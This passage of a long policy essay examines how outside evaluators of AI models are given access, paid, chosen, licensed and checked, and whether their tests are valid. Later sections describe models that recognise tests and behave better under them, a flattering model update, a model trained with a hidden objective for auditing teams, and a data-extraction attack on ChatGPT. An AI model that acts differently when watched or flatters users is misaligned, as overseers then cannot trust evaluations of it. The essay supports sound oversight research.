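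A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make the final decision. European regulators already settle disputes over researchers' access to social media data in a similar way. Arbitration would be less useful for an evaluator with ten days to test a model, unless the arbitrator could decide within hours or the release could be delayed.

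"Insufficient evidence" can also be misused, because a cautious evaluator could give that verdict every time and never be wrong. Kalkar and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to support the finding by saying what was missing and what evidence would have settled the question.

### Researchers nobody invited

Many people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer and use an ordinary account. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or collecting outputs automatically. These rules are meant for criminals and competitors, but they also restrict researchers, who have to ask a chatbot for help with fraud to test whether it will comply. The company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

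Companies have banned people who published embarrassing results. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film concept artist Reid Southen after he reported that it would produce images very close to scenes from well-known films. Researchers who depend on an account for their work may decide not to test a company's models at all, and there is no way to count how many studies this prevents.

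American law only partly protects outside evaluators. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue, and it's unclear how far the policy covers research on subjects such as bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the problems they described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

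In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published the same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a flaw before publishing it. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this work. Researchers need both, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

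Companies can reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Messages alone often won't show which one sent them, since someone testing a model's knowledge of pathogens and someone planning an attack may ask the same questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organisations, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, and that anyone suspended should be able to appeal. If companies did the vetting, they could favour friendly researchers and exclude critics.

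A safe harbour is a limited concession. The company doesn't have to switch off any safeguards or share any secrets, and a researcher who breaks the rules and causes harm loses the protection. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours on similar conditions, because too broad a promise could leave nobody liable for real damage.

### Following one flaw report

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. In 2023 a group of academics and Google researchers found they could get ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November, after the 90-day wait common in computer security. It probably helped that the group included well-known security researchers, who knew how such disclosures work.

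Most people who notice a flaw don't have that experience. Longpre's 2025 paper on in-house evaluation proposes a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and a central body to pass reports on.

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi notices that a chatbot, when asked in Swahili, sometimes recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller for a baby. Under a system like the one Longpre proposes, the nurse would record the product and version, the date, the question and answer, who could be hurt, and how often the error occurs. If the nurse asks the question 50 times and gets a dangerous answer six times, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 24%, and the company can see that the error recurs.

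The company gives the report a number, reproduces the problem and agrees on a publication date. After the company changes the model, the nurse asks the question another 50 times and gets no dangerous answers. That is encouraging but not enough, because if 5% of answers were still dangerous, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 50 attempts. The company can ask the question thousands of times, in other languages and about other drugs, and should publish the results with the nurse's report.

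Other developers' models may make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained on similar text. A central body could send the nurse's report to all the developers at once and give them the same deadline. Without one, the nurse would have to find the right address at each company and follow different rules for each.

Some reports are too dangerous to publish in full. If a flaw concerned a pathogen, for example, evaluators could publish which models were affected, how serious the problem was and whether the companies had fixed it, but leave out the questions that exposed it. They would give the full report only to people who could fix the flaw or confirm that the fix had worked.

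## Who should pay, choose and check the evaluators?

Evaluators with full access and freedom to publish may still go easy on a developer if they need its next contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers there changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of several hundred factories, and compared the results with those under the old system.

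### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. An audit firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and boiler fumes, and files a report. The factory chooses and pays the firm. On paper, the safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

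*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the pollution audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

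The researchers divided 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups at random. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, one group carried on as before. The other group worked under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
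- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to roughly 5%.

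Factories in the group with the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate is also affected by a few extreme readings in the other group. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

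Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

### Why the changes worked as a package

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the rechecks. Reported pollution had been falling under the new rules but jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more candid. That comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

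The researchers expected the changes to depend on each other, and a simple AI example shows why. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh but honest report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, honesty costs the evaluator $2.5 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost business, leniency costs only $1 million on average. The evaluator therefore has a financial incentive to be lenient.

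If rechecks raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $4 million, and honesty would be more profitable. A neutral body that assigned evaluators could get the same result, because the developer would no longer control who got the next contract. But without rechecks, the developer could still offer the evaluator money or other work on the side. And if the fee didn't cover a proper test, even an honest evaluator would have to do a less thorough one.

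The Gujarat result would be harder to reproduce in AI. Duflo and colleagues could assign auditors at random because dozens of firms could do the same job, whereas an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in hacking. The colleges could measure the same chimney again with the same equipment, but two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The regulator also acted on what it learned, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would willingly pay for stricter auditors.

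### Enron and the auditor's other business

Auditors can also have more to lose than the audit fee. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen would have risked losing both if it had refused to approve Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits.

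The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron. The partners who ran the account depended on it much more. A large evaluation firm may therefore be less independent than its size suggests if the people who sign the report depend on one client for their careers. Still, Enron is a single case, and studies of many companies have found mixed evidence of a link between consulting fees and lenient audits.

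Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but directors independent of management now make the decision. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

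Agencies that rate the safety of bonds have a similar problem, since the companies selling the bonds usually pay for the ratings. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, with one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if money influenced the ratings.

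### Four ways to pay for AI evaluation

The same choices arise in AI, and each way of paying leaves some pressure on the evaluator.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Developers, through a shared fund | A neutral administrator | Developers may leave a voluntary fund or try to influence the administrator |
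| Taxpayers | The government | Politicians may cut the budget or steer the work |
| Donors | The donors and the evaluator | Donors may have interests in AI, and the developer can refuse access |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic and assess whether the models were aligned. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet.

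Accenture has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. TechInformed's *Accenture Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30000 employee training program* describes a joint business group that will train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, including engineers who install it for clients. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they could damage a product their own colleagues sell.

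Kalkar and colleagues want a rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. That rule would not cover much of Accenture's conflict of interest, because Accenture earns money by helping other companies use Claude. A pooled fund wouldn't remove the conflict either. A better rule would also cover income that depends on the success of the evaluated product.

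There are arguments in Accenture's favour. It knows how businesses use Claude in practice, which a small research group may not, and it would suffer if it installed a faulty product for thousands of clients. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would equal only about 1.4% of one year's revenue, which is roughly $70 billion. But Enron was also a small client for Andersen as a whole. Anthropic also has a team from METR, which it doesn't pay. If the two evaluators examine the same questions, readers may be able to compare their findings.

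### Pooled fees and neutral assignment

Developers could keep paying for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that want an audit, and assign each developer an accredited firm without a conflict of interest. The firm would have little reason to please the developer, since the developer couldn't hire it again. Some of the fees would help new audit firms enter the market.

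The main weakness of this plan is that participation would be voluntary. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of the budget, and one leaves after a harsh report. The clearinghouse would lose 20% of its income, and its staff would know that another harsh report could lose them more. By contrast, Gujarat's factories couldn't opt out of their new auditors. A voluntary fund might still work if large customers or insurers insisted on its audits.

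Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory and put a separate administrator in charge of the money. Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan. The administrator would reject technically weak or insecure plans before comparing prices, so that evaluators couldn't win just by being cheap. A developer could object to the chosen evaluator if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

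This plan comes close to the Gujarat rules, though the administrator would need to keep evaluators from predicting which parts of their work would be repeated. It is also much more complicated. Someone would have to set fees, judge bids and settle complaints, and most of the necessary institutions don't exist. If only two or three evaluators were qualified for a job, developers could still learn which was most lenient and look for reasons to object to the others.

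Competing companies that pool money for assessments have to avoid breaking competition law. Partly for this reason, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends an independent nonprofit as administrator. It cites the example of the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran at first. The plan would pay only assessors with a record of red teaming and good internal security.

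Since 1992, American drug companies have paid compulsory fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of their products. A company can't choose a different reviewer or get its money back after a rejection. But the agency now depends on this income for much of its drug work, and critics worry that it has come to see the companies as customers. Another precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US government and vehicle makers. One committee chooses the research and another reviews it, and the funders are not represented on either.

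### Public money, donations and the Youth AI Safety Institute

A government can pay for evaluation from taxes, as Britain does with the AI Security Institute. The evaluators then don't need developers' money, and citizens who benefit from safer models share the cost. But people who don't profit from AI also have to pay for checking developers' products, which is one reason Kalkar and colleagues prefer fees. A public evaluator can also struggle to hire, because AI companies pay far more than governments do.

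Donations let an evaluator work without money from companies or the government. A donor can also fund research that no customer would buy, such as a new way to test models for deception. However, donors can withdraw their support, and some of the people most interested in AI have invested in it. An evaluator that depends on one wealthy donor may be no more independent than one that depends on a developer.

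Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute takes both philanthropic donations and industry money. Modelled on independent crash-test programmes for cars, the institute will test the AI products that children use most, publish ratings for parents and set standards for developers. It also plans to build tests that developers can run themselves. In its launch announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) named several financiers and the Walton Family Foundation among the institute's philanthropic funders. It also listed Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related funders", so the institute will rate products from some of the companies that help pay for it.

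The institute has some protection against its funders. It alone sets its standards and decides what to publish, and it excludes current employees and affiliates of its funders from its board of advisers. Common Sense Media had already published critical assessments of ChatGPT and Claude. The institute tests products that anyone can use, so a funder that disliked its rating couldn't easily stop the next test by refusing access.

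Even with these safeguards, a funder can decline to renew its grant. The rule on advisers also allows people who used to work in the industry. One adviser, John Giannandrea, used to run AI work at Google and Apple, so he has useful knowledge but also long-standing ties to the industry. The American crash-test programme that the institute resembles has a better arrangement, because it is funded by insurers, who lose money when cars are unsafe. AI developers, by contrast, gain from good ratings whether or not those ratings are accurate.

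The institute could reduce the pressure by asking its funders to pay several years in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It put an initial $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust, though the board still needs new money from Meta from time to time. The institute could also publish the size of each grant and let an outside group repeat some of its tests. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's products consistently did better in the institute's ratings than in the outside group's tests, while Google's did not, parents would have good reason to distrust the ratings.

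### Licences, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Whoever pays, someone has to decide which evaluators are good enough. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that a September accord between the White House and large AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. One developer could therefore keep the promise with a thorough review and another with a superficial one. The accord does leave this gap, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter requirements.

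Many proposals would give the job of evaluation to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed or designated outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. An IVO could be a large company, a nonprofit or a small consultancy. Several American states have passed laws on IVOs, and Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* argues for a market in which IVOs compete and customers reward rigorous work. The bond-rating agencies showed that competition rewards rigour only if customers want it.

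Kalkar and colleagues would license each IVO only for the work it had shown it could do. An organisation qualified to test AI tutors in classrooms would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking ability. Its findings would apply only to the version and use it had examined. For example, if a company built a maths tutor on a frontier model, the IVO would examine the tutor with pupils and teachers, and would have to do so again if the company switched to a newer model. The IVO would provide evidence, and regulators, courts or schools would decide how to act on it.

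Licensing evaluators can achieve nothing if their task is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law covered so little that it seems not to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. A company with a certificate from such an audit might look safer without having changed anything.

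Accreditation means that an outside body recognises an evaluator as competent and independent. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. The accreditor could check qualifications and written procedures, but these are weak evidence that an evaluator finds real problems. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which test their analysts with samples whose correct results are already known, sometimes without telling the analysts which samples are tests.

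An accreditor could test an AI evaluator by planting a flaw in a copy of a model and seeing whether the evaluator finds it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did. Such a test is the nearest AI equivalent of Gujarat's rechecks, because the accreditor knows the right answer. But it shows only that an evaluator can find flaws like the planted ones, and real flaws may be subtler.

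Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *Financial Assurance*, part of the US agency NTIA's work on AI accountability, records similar suggestions from members of the public. Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body might check evaluators' work by reexamining a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and those that had drawn credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. One with serious or repeated failures would get no new work until the body had reviewed its licence.

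The PCAOB's record is partly encouraging, because its inspectors regularly find bad work that the public would otherwise not hear about. In 2023 they found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate for audits in general is lower, but 46% is still a poor result after two decades of supervision.

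The PCAOB has also had staff leak its inspection plans. An employee who moved to the accounting firm KPMG took confidential information about which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. Former colleagues later leaked more, and KPMG staff used it to improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and over employees who had cheated on training exams. Random rechecks lose much of their value if the people being checked know in advance which work will be inspected.

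### One small social world

KPMG got advance warning of its inspections from people who had moved between the inspector and the firm. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI models, and many of them have worked for the companies they examine or have friends there. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who leads a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, both used to work at OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff.

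This experience is often why the evaluators are good at their work. A former employee knows which logs exist and which questions will get an evasive answer. Evaluators with friends at a developer can still be critical, as METR was in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The greater danger is that evaluators and developers share the same assumptions. If both groups think mainly about catastrophic risks, they may overlook an AI system that wrongly refuses people welfare payments, even if they do their work honestly. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people who know the places where AI is used. Disabled people, for instance, could help test whether a product works for them.

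Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If evaluators must wait before joining a developer, the developer will find it harder to reward leniency with a job. When people leave a developer to become evaluators, a wait gives their loyalty time to fade and makes them less likely to judge decisions they helped make.

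Long waits would leave an already small field with even fewer evaluators. If half of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year wait would exclude half the workforce. The rule could instead apply only to evaluations of a person's former employer. Waiting also doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by owning shares. After two years, a former employee may still own stock worth more than a lifetime's salary as an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member owned shares in it.

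### Government testers, private bodies or both

Government testers have some advantages that no private firm can match. They can use classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, a legislature can give them the power to demand access, and they don't need to win clients. But a government that relied only on its own staff would have to keep up with a fast-moving industry that can hire away the government's best people. The 737 MAX showed the danger of a regulator not fully understanding what a company has built. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because they doubt that governments alone will have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Several of these researchers work for organisations that could become such auditors.

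Political influence is the most serious objection to a government monopoly. Officials could delay a critical report on a company whose owner supports the president, or order a hostile investigation of one whose owner doesn't. They may also want the country's developers to beat foreign ones. Priorities can also change without any misconduct, as they did in June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to American competitiveness. Voters are entitled to make such changes, but an evaluator whose mission changes with each election will struggle to produce results that people of all parties trust.

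The Federation of American Scientists argues that this risk has grown because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It cites *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies when a law is unclear, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. The federation concludes that government should supervise private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself.

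But the same politicians could put pressure on the supervisor. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, removed the board's chairman in 2021, and the next permanent chair left at the SEC's request in 2025, both within months of a new president taking office. A government that controlled licences could threaten an evaluator that criticised a favoured company, and the evaluator might have no other source of income. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the licensing body needn't be part of the government. ABET, for example, is a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, using published criteria, expert reviews and formal appeals.

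A mixture of government and private evaluators could make such pressure harder to apply. Government testers could handle questions that require secret information, licensed private evaluators could handle the rest, and each could recheck some of the other's work. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents thought that combining IVOs with other forms of oversight would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone. The survey only measured opinions, and no country has yet compared the arrangements. A mixture also costs more, and when several bodies share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked the difficult parts.

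Random assignment would help here too. If the administrator draws the evaluator by lot from a published list of qualified organisations, a minister has as little chance as a developer of picking a friendly one. The minister could still try to influence who gets onto the list, so evaluators need a way to appeal if the licensing body rejects or removes them.

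## Are the tests good enough for independence to matter?

An evaluator with neutral funding and full freedom to publish can still get the wrong answer if its test is poor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report on outside evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI, raises questions about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

Suppose a test exposes a certain danger in 40% of the models that have it, and a developer explains away half of the bad results. The developer then acts on only 20% of the dangerous models. An independent evaluator that explains nothing away would catch 40%, but still miss more than half. With a better test that exposes the danger in 80% of them, the developer would catch 40% and the independent evaluator 80%. Independence helps with either test, but in this example it helps twice as much with the better one.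 The example assumes that the independent evaluator can run the test as well as the developer, which is often untrue.

### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* argues that validity depends on the claim as well as on the test. A high score on maths olympiad problems is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weak evidence that it can reason about a legal dispute in which half the facts are missing. Developers like to test broad abilities such as "reasoning" because they expect those abilities to be useful for many tasks, but valid tests of a broad ability are much harder to design than valid tests of a specific task.

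Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the result supports. Anthropic's rice exercise, for example, measured how well biologists could plan a crop defence on paper, but the threshold it informed concerns weapons programs, which would also involve laboratory work and hard-to-get materials. Nobody should run the real experiment, so an outside evaluator would need a substitute too.

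Six pairs is also a very small sample. If generalists and experts did equally well with the model's help, generalist pairs would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise therefore can't establish that the generalists were better, although it would be worrying enough if they only matched the experts.

A test can also mark right answers wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks. It had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that could reject a working solution. Engineers had already screened the whole set for such faults in 2024. Independence alone does not make a test valid, because anyone who ran the same tasks independently would have rejected the same solutions.

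### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks. If a model has memorised a fraction *c* of the questions and can answer a fraction *p* of the others, it will score *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that has memorised 20% of the questions and can answer 60% of the others will score 68% rather than 60%, whoever runs the test.

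Wohnig and colleagues cite searches that found overlaps of more than 45% between question-answering benchmarks and text the models could have learned from. They also cite a study of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, in which GPT-4 supplied a hidden answer option in 57% of cases. It could have guessed some options from the others, so it had probably memorised fewer questions than that, but the figure is far above chance.

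Leaked questions don't always raise scores by much. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new questions to match a well-known set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, but the leading models did about as well on both sets.

A developer can also raise a score without using any of the real questions. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often "teach to the test" by training on similar material. Searching the training data for copies of the questions won't reveal this.

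### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers know a model can break into a computer if it does so during a test, but a failure may only mean that they set the model up badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, with no reliable way to tell how far above it the true level is.

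The way a test is run can change the score enormously. In 2024 Google researchers reran part of a Meta benchmark on finding and exploiting software bugs. They gave the models a debugger and other tools that human specialists use, let them reason at length and allowed several attempts. The top score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

Evaluators can also miss a dangerous ability by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. The 2024 paper argues that to rule out misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, which may be possible only if the attackers lack some of the evaluators' models and tools.

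Independence may make this weakness worse. The people who trained a model usually know best how to get good work out of it, even if they have less reason to try when the work is dangerous. Outsiders often get limited access and information, and little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

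### Models that notice the test

Apollo Research (2026) warns that if a deceptive model can tell a test from real use, it could appear harmless in tests and behave differently once deployed.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. A second evaluator who ran the same tests would also underestimate the rate, as official laboratories underestimated emissions from Volkswagen's cars.

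Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related problem that Transluce found in August 2026. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model seemed to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer do, so testers can't spot the change by reading the reasoning. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

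This result suggests that outsiders have a small advantage because they can pose as ordinary customers. Evaluators who work inside a developer, using its laptops and accounts, may lose that advantage.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with models that can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic tried one white-box method in 2025 by weakening signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to track whether a scenario was fake. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. The method is promising, but testers can't be sure they have found every relevant signal.

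In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) criticise oversight built on benchmarks because it misses how models "perform for the test". They want a system that would "govern through inquiry". Records of real use would help such an inquiry, but they exist only after people start using the model.

### From a tested model to a product in use

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system which passed a test last month may behave differently today, and that it can answer the same question differently even without an update. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o as an update in April 2025, so an outside report from March would have described a better-behaved model under the same name. Independence can make this problem worse, because outsiders usually learn of a change after the developer does.

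Even an up-to-date test of a model may be a poor measure of how well the product works. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical cases and asked what was wrong and what to do. Three language models from 2024, tested alone, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. A test of the models' medical knowledge would not have revealed that some people left out important symptoms and others missed the right suggestion when the model made it.

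AI agents widen the gap because they take many steps without supervision. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so a tester has to watch them do the whole task. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, conclude that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to agents.

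Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) make a similar complaint about static benchmarks and short tests in general, and argue that American public law already gives government the authority to require continuing evaluation.

Evaluators can examine how people built and used a product as well as its results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed interviews for everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects, and a scale for rating each stage of the work. They tried the method on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. The evidence is early, because the researchers tested their own method on two systems and interviewed six experts about it. They don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

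### Sealed questions that change every round

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a testing system modelled on human exams such as the American SAT. A network of contributors writes the questions and keeps them secret. Before each round, the contributors publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Every model then takes the test in the same sealed environment, which logs all inputs and outputs.

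Afterwards, the organisers reveal a random sample of the questions so others can check them against the hash and look for errors or leaks. Each round, they retire a fixed share of the questions and write new ones. They may publish the retired questions for research, but never use them for scoring again. Contributors gain or lose reputation based on the quality of their work, and questions from those with a poor record count for less.

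Independent evaluation can reduce the problem of leaked test questions, because a developer can't keep a test secret from itself. But the outside evaluator has to write new questions instead of reusing a public benchmark.

New questions make scores harder to compare. If this year's model scores 70% and last year's scored 66% on an easier set, the difference understates the improvement. The organisers can test the older model again on the new questions, but only if its developer still offers it. Keeping questions secret doesn't fix bad ones, and most people can't spot a bad question until the organisers retire it. Wohnig and colleagues want PeerBench to complement open benchmarks, not replace them.

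The sealed environment also needs a copy of the model, which a frontier developer is unlikely to hand over. If the organisers instead send their questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this with cryptographically secure environments, which are meant to keep the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

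Google DeepMind worked with AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage leads. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes AVERI's Carly Tryens, who calls the approach a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". It also quotes Brundage, who says AVERI took no payment for the work. The approach protects both sides' secrets, but it doesn't affect how good the questions are.

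### Expert criteria applied by automated judges

Many important questions about AI have no answer key. In October 2026 Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI described a way to grade large numbers of answers to such questions. Senior experts discuss real AI answers and explain their reasoning, and staff turn that reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label examples, and engineers adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts' labels. They then test the judge on examples they had set aside.

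The first application was AI answers about the news. When two experts classified the types of sources in these answers, their agreement score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned politically. The score for political lean was just below the paper's minimum of 0.67, so the standards worked less well on one of the most contentious questions. The judge did well against the experts' agreed verdicts on neutrality, scoring 0.86 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

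Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their source-quality judge with two AI coding agents that had written their own criteria.

| Agreement with the experts | Judge with expert standards | Claude alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
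| Average error on whole answers (out of 100) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

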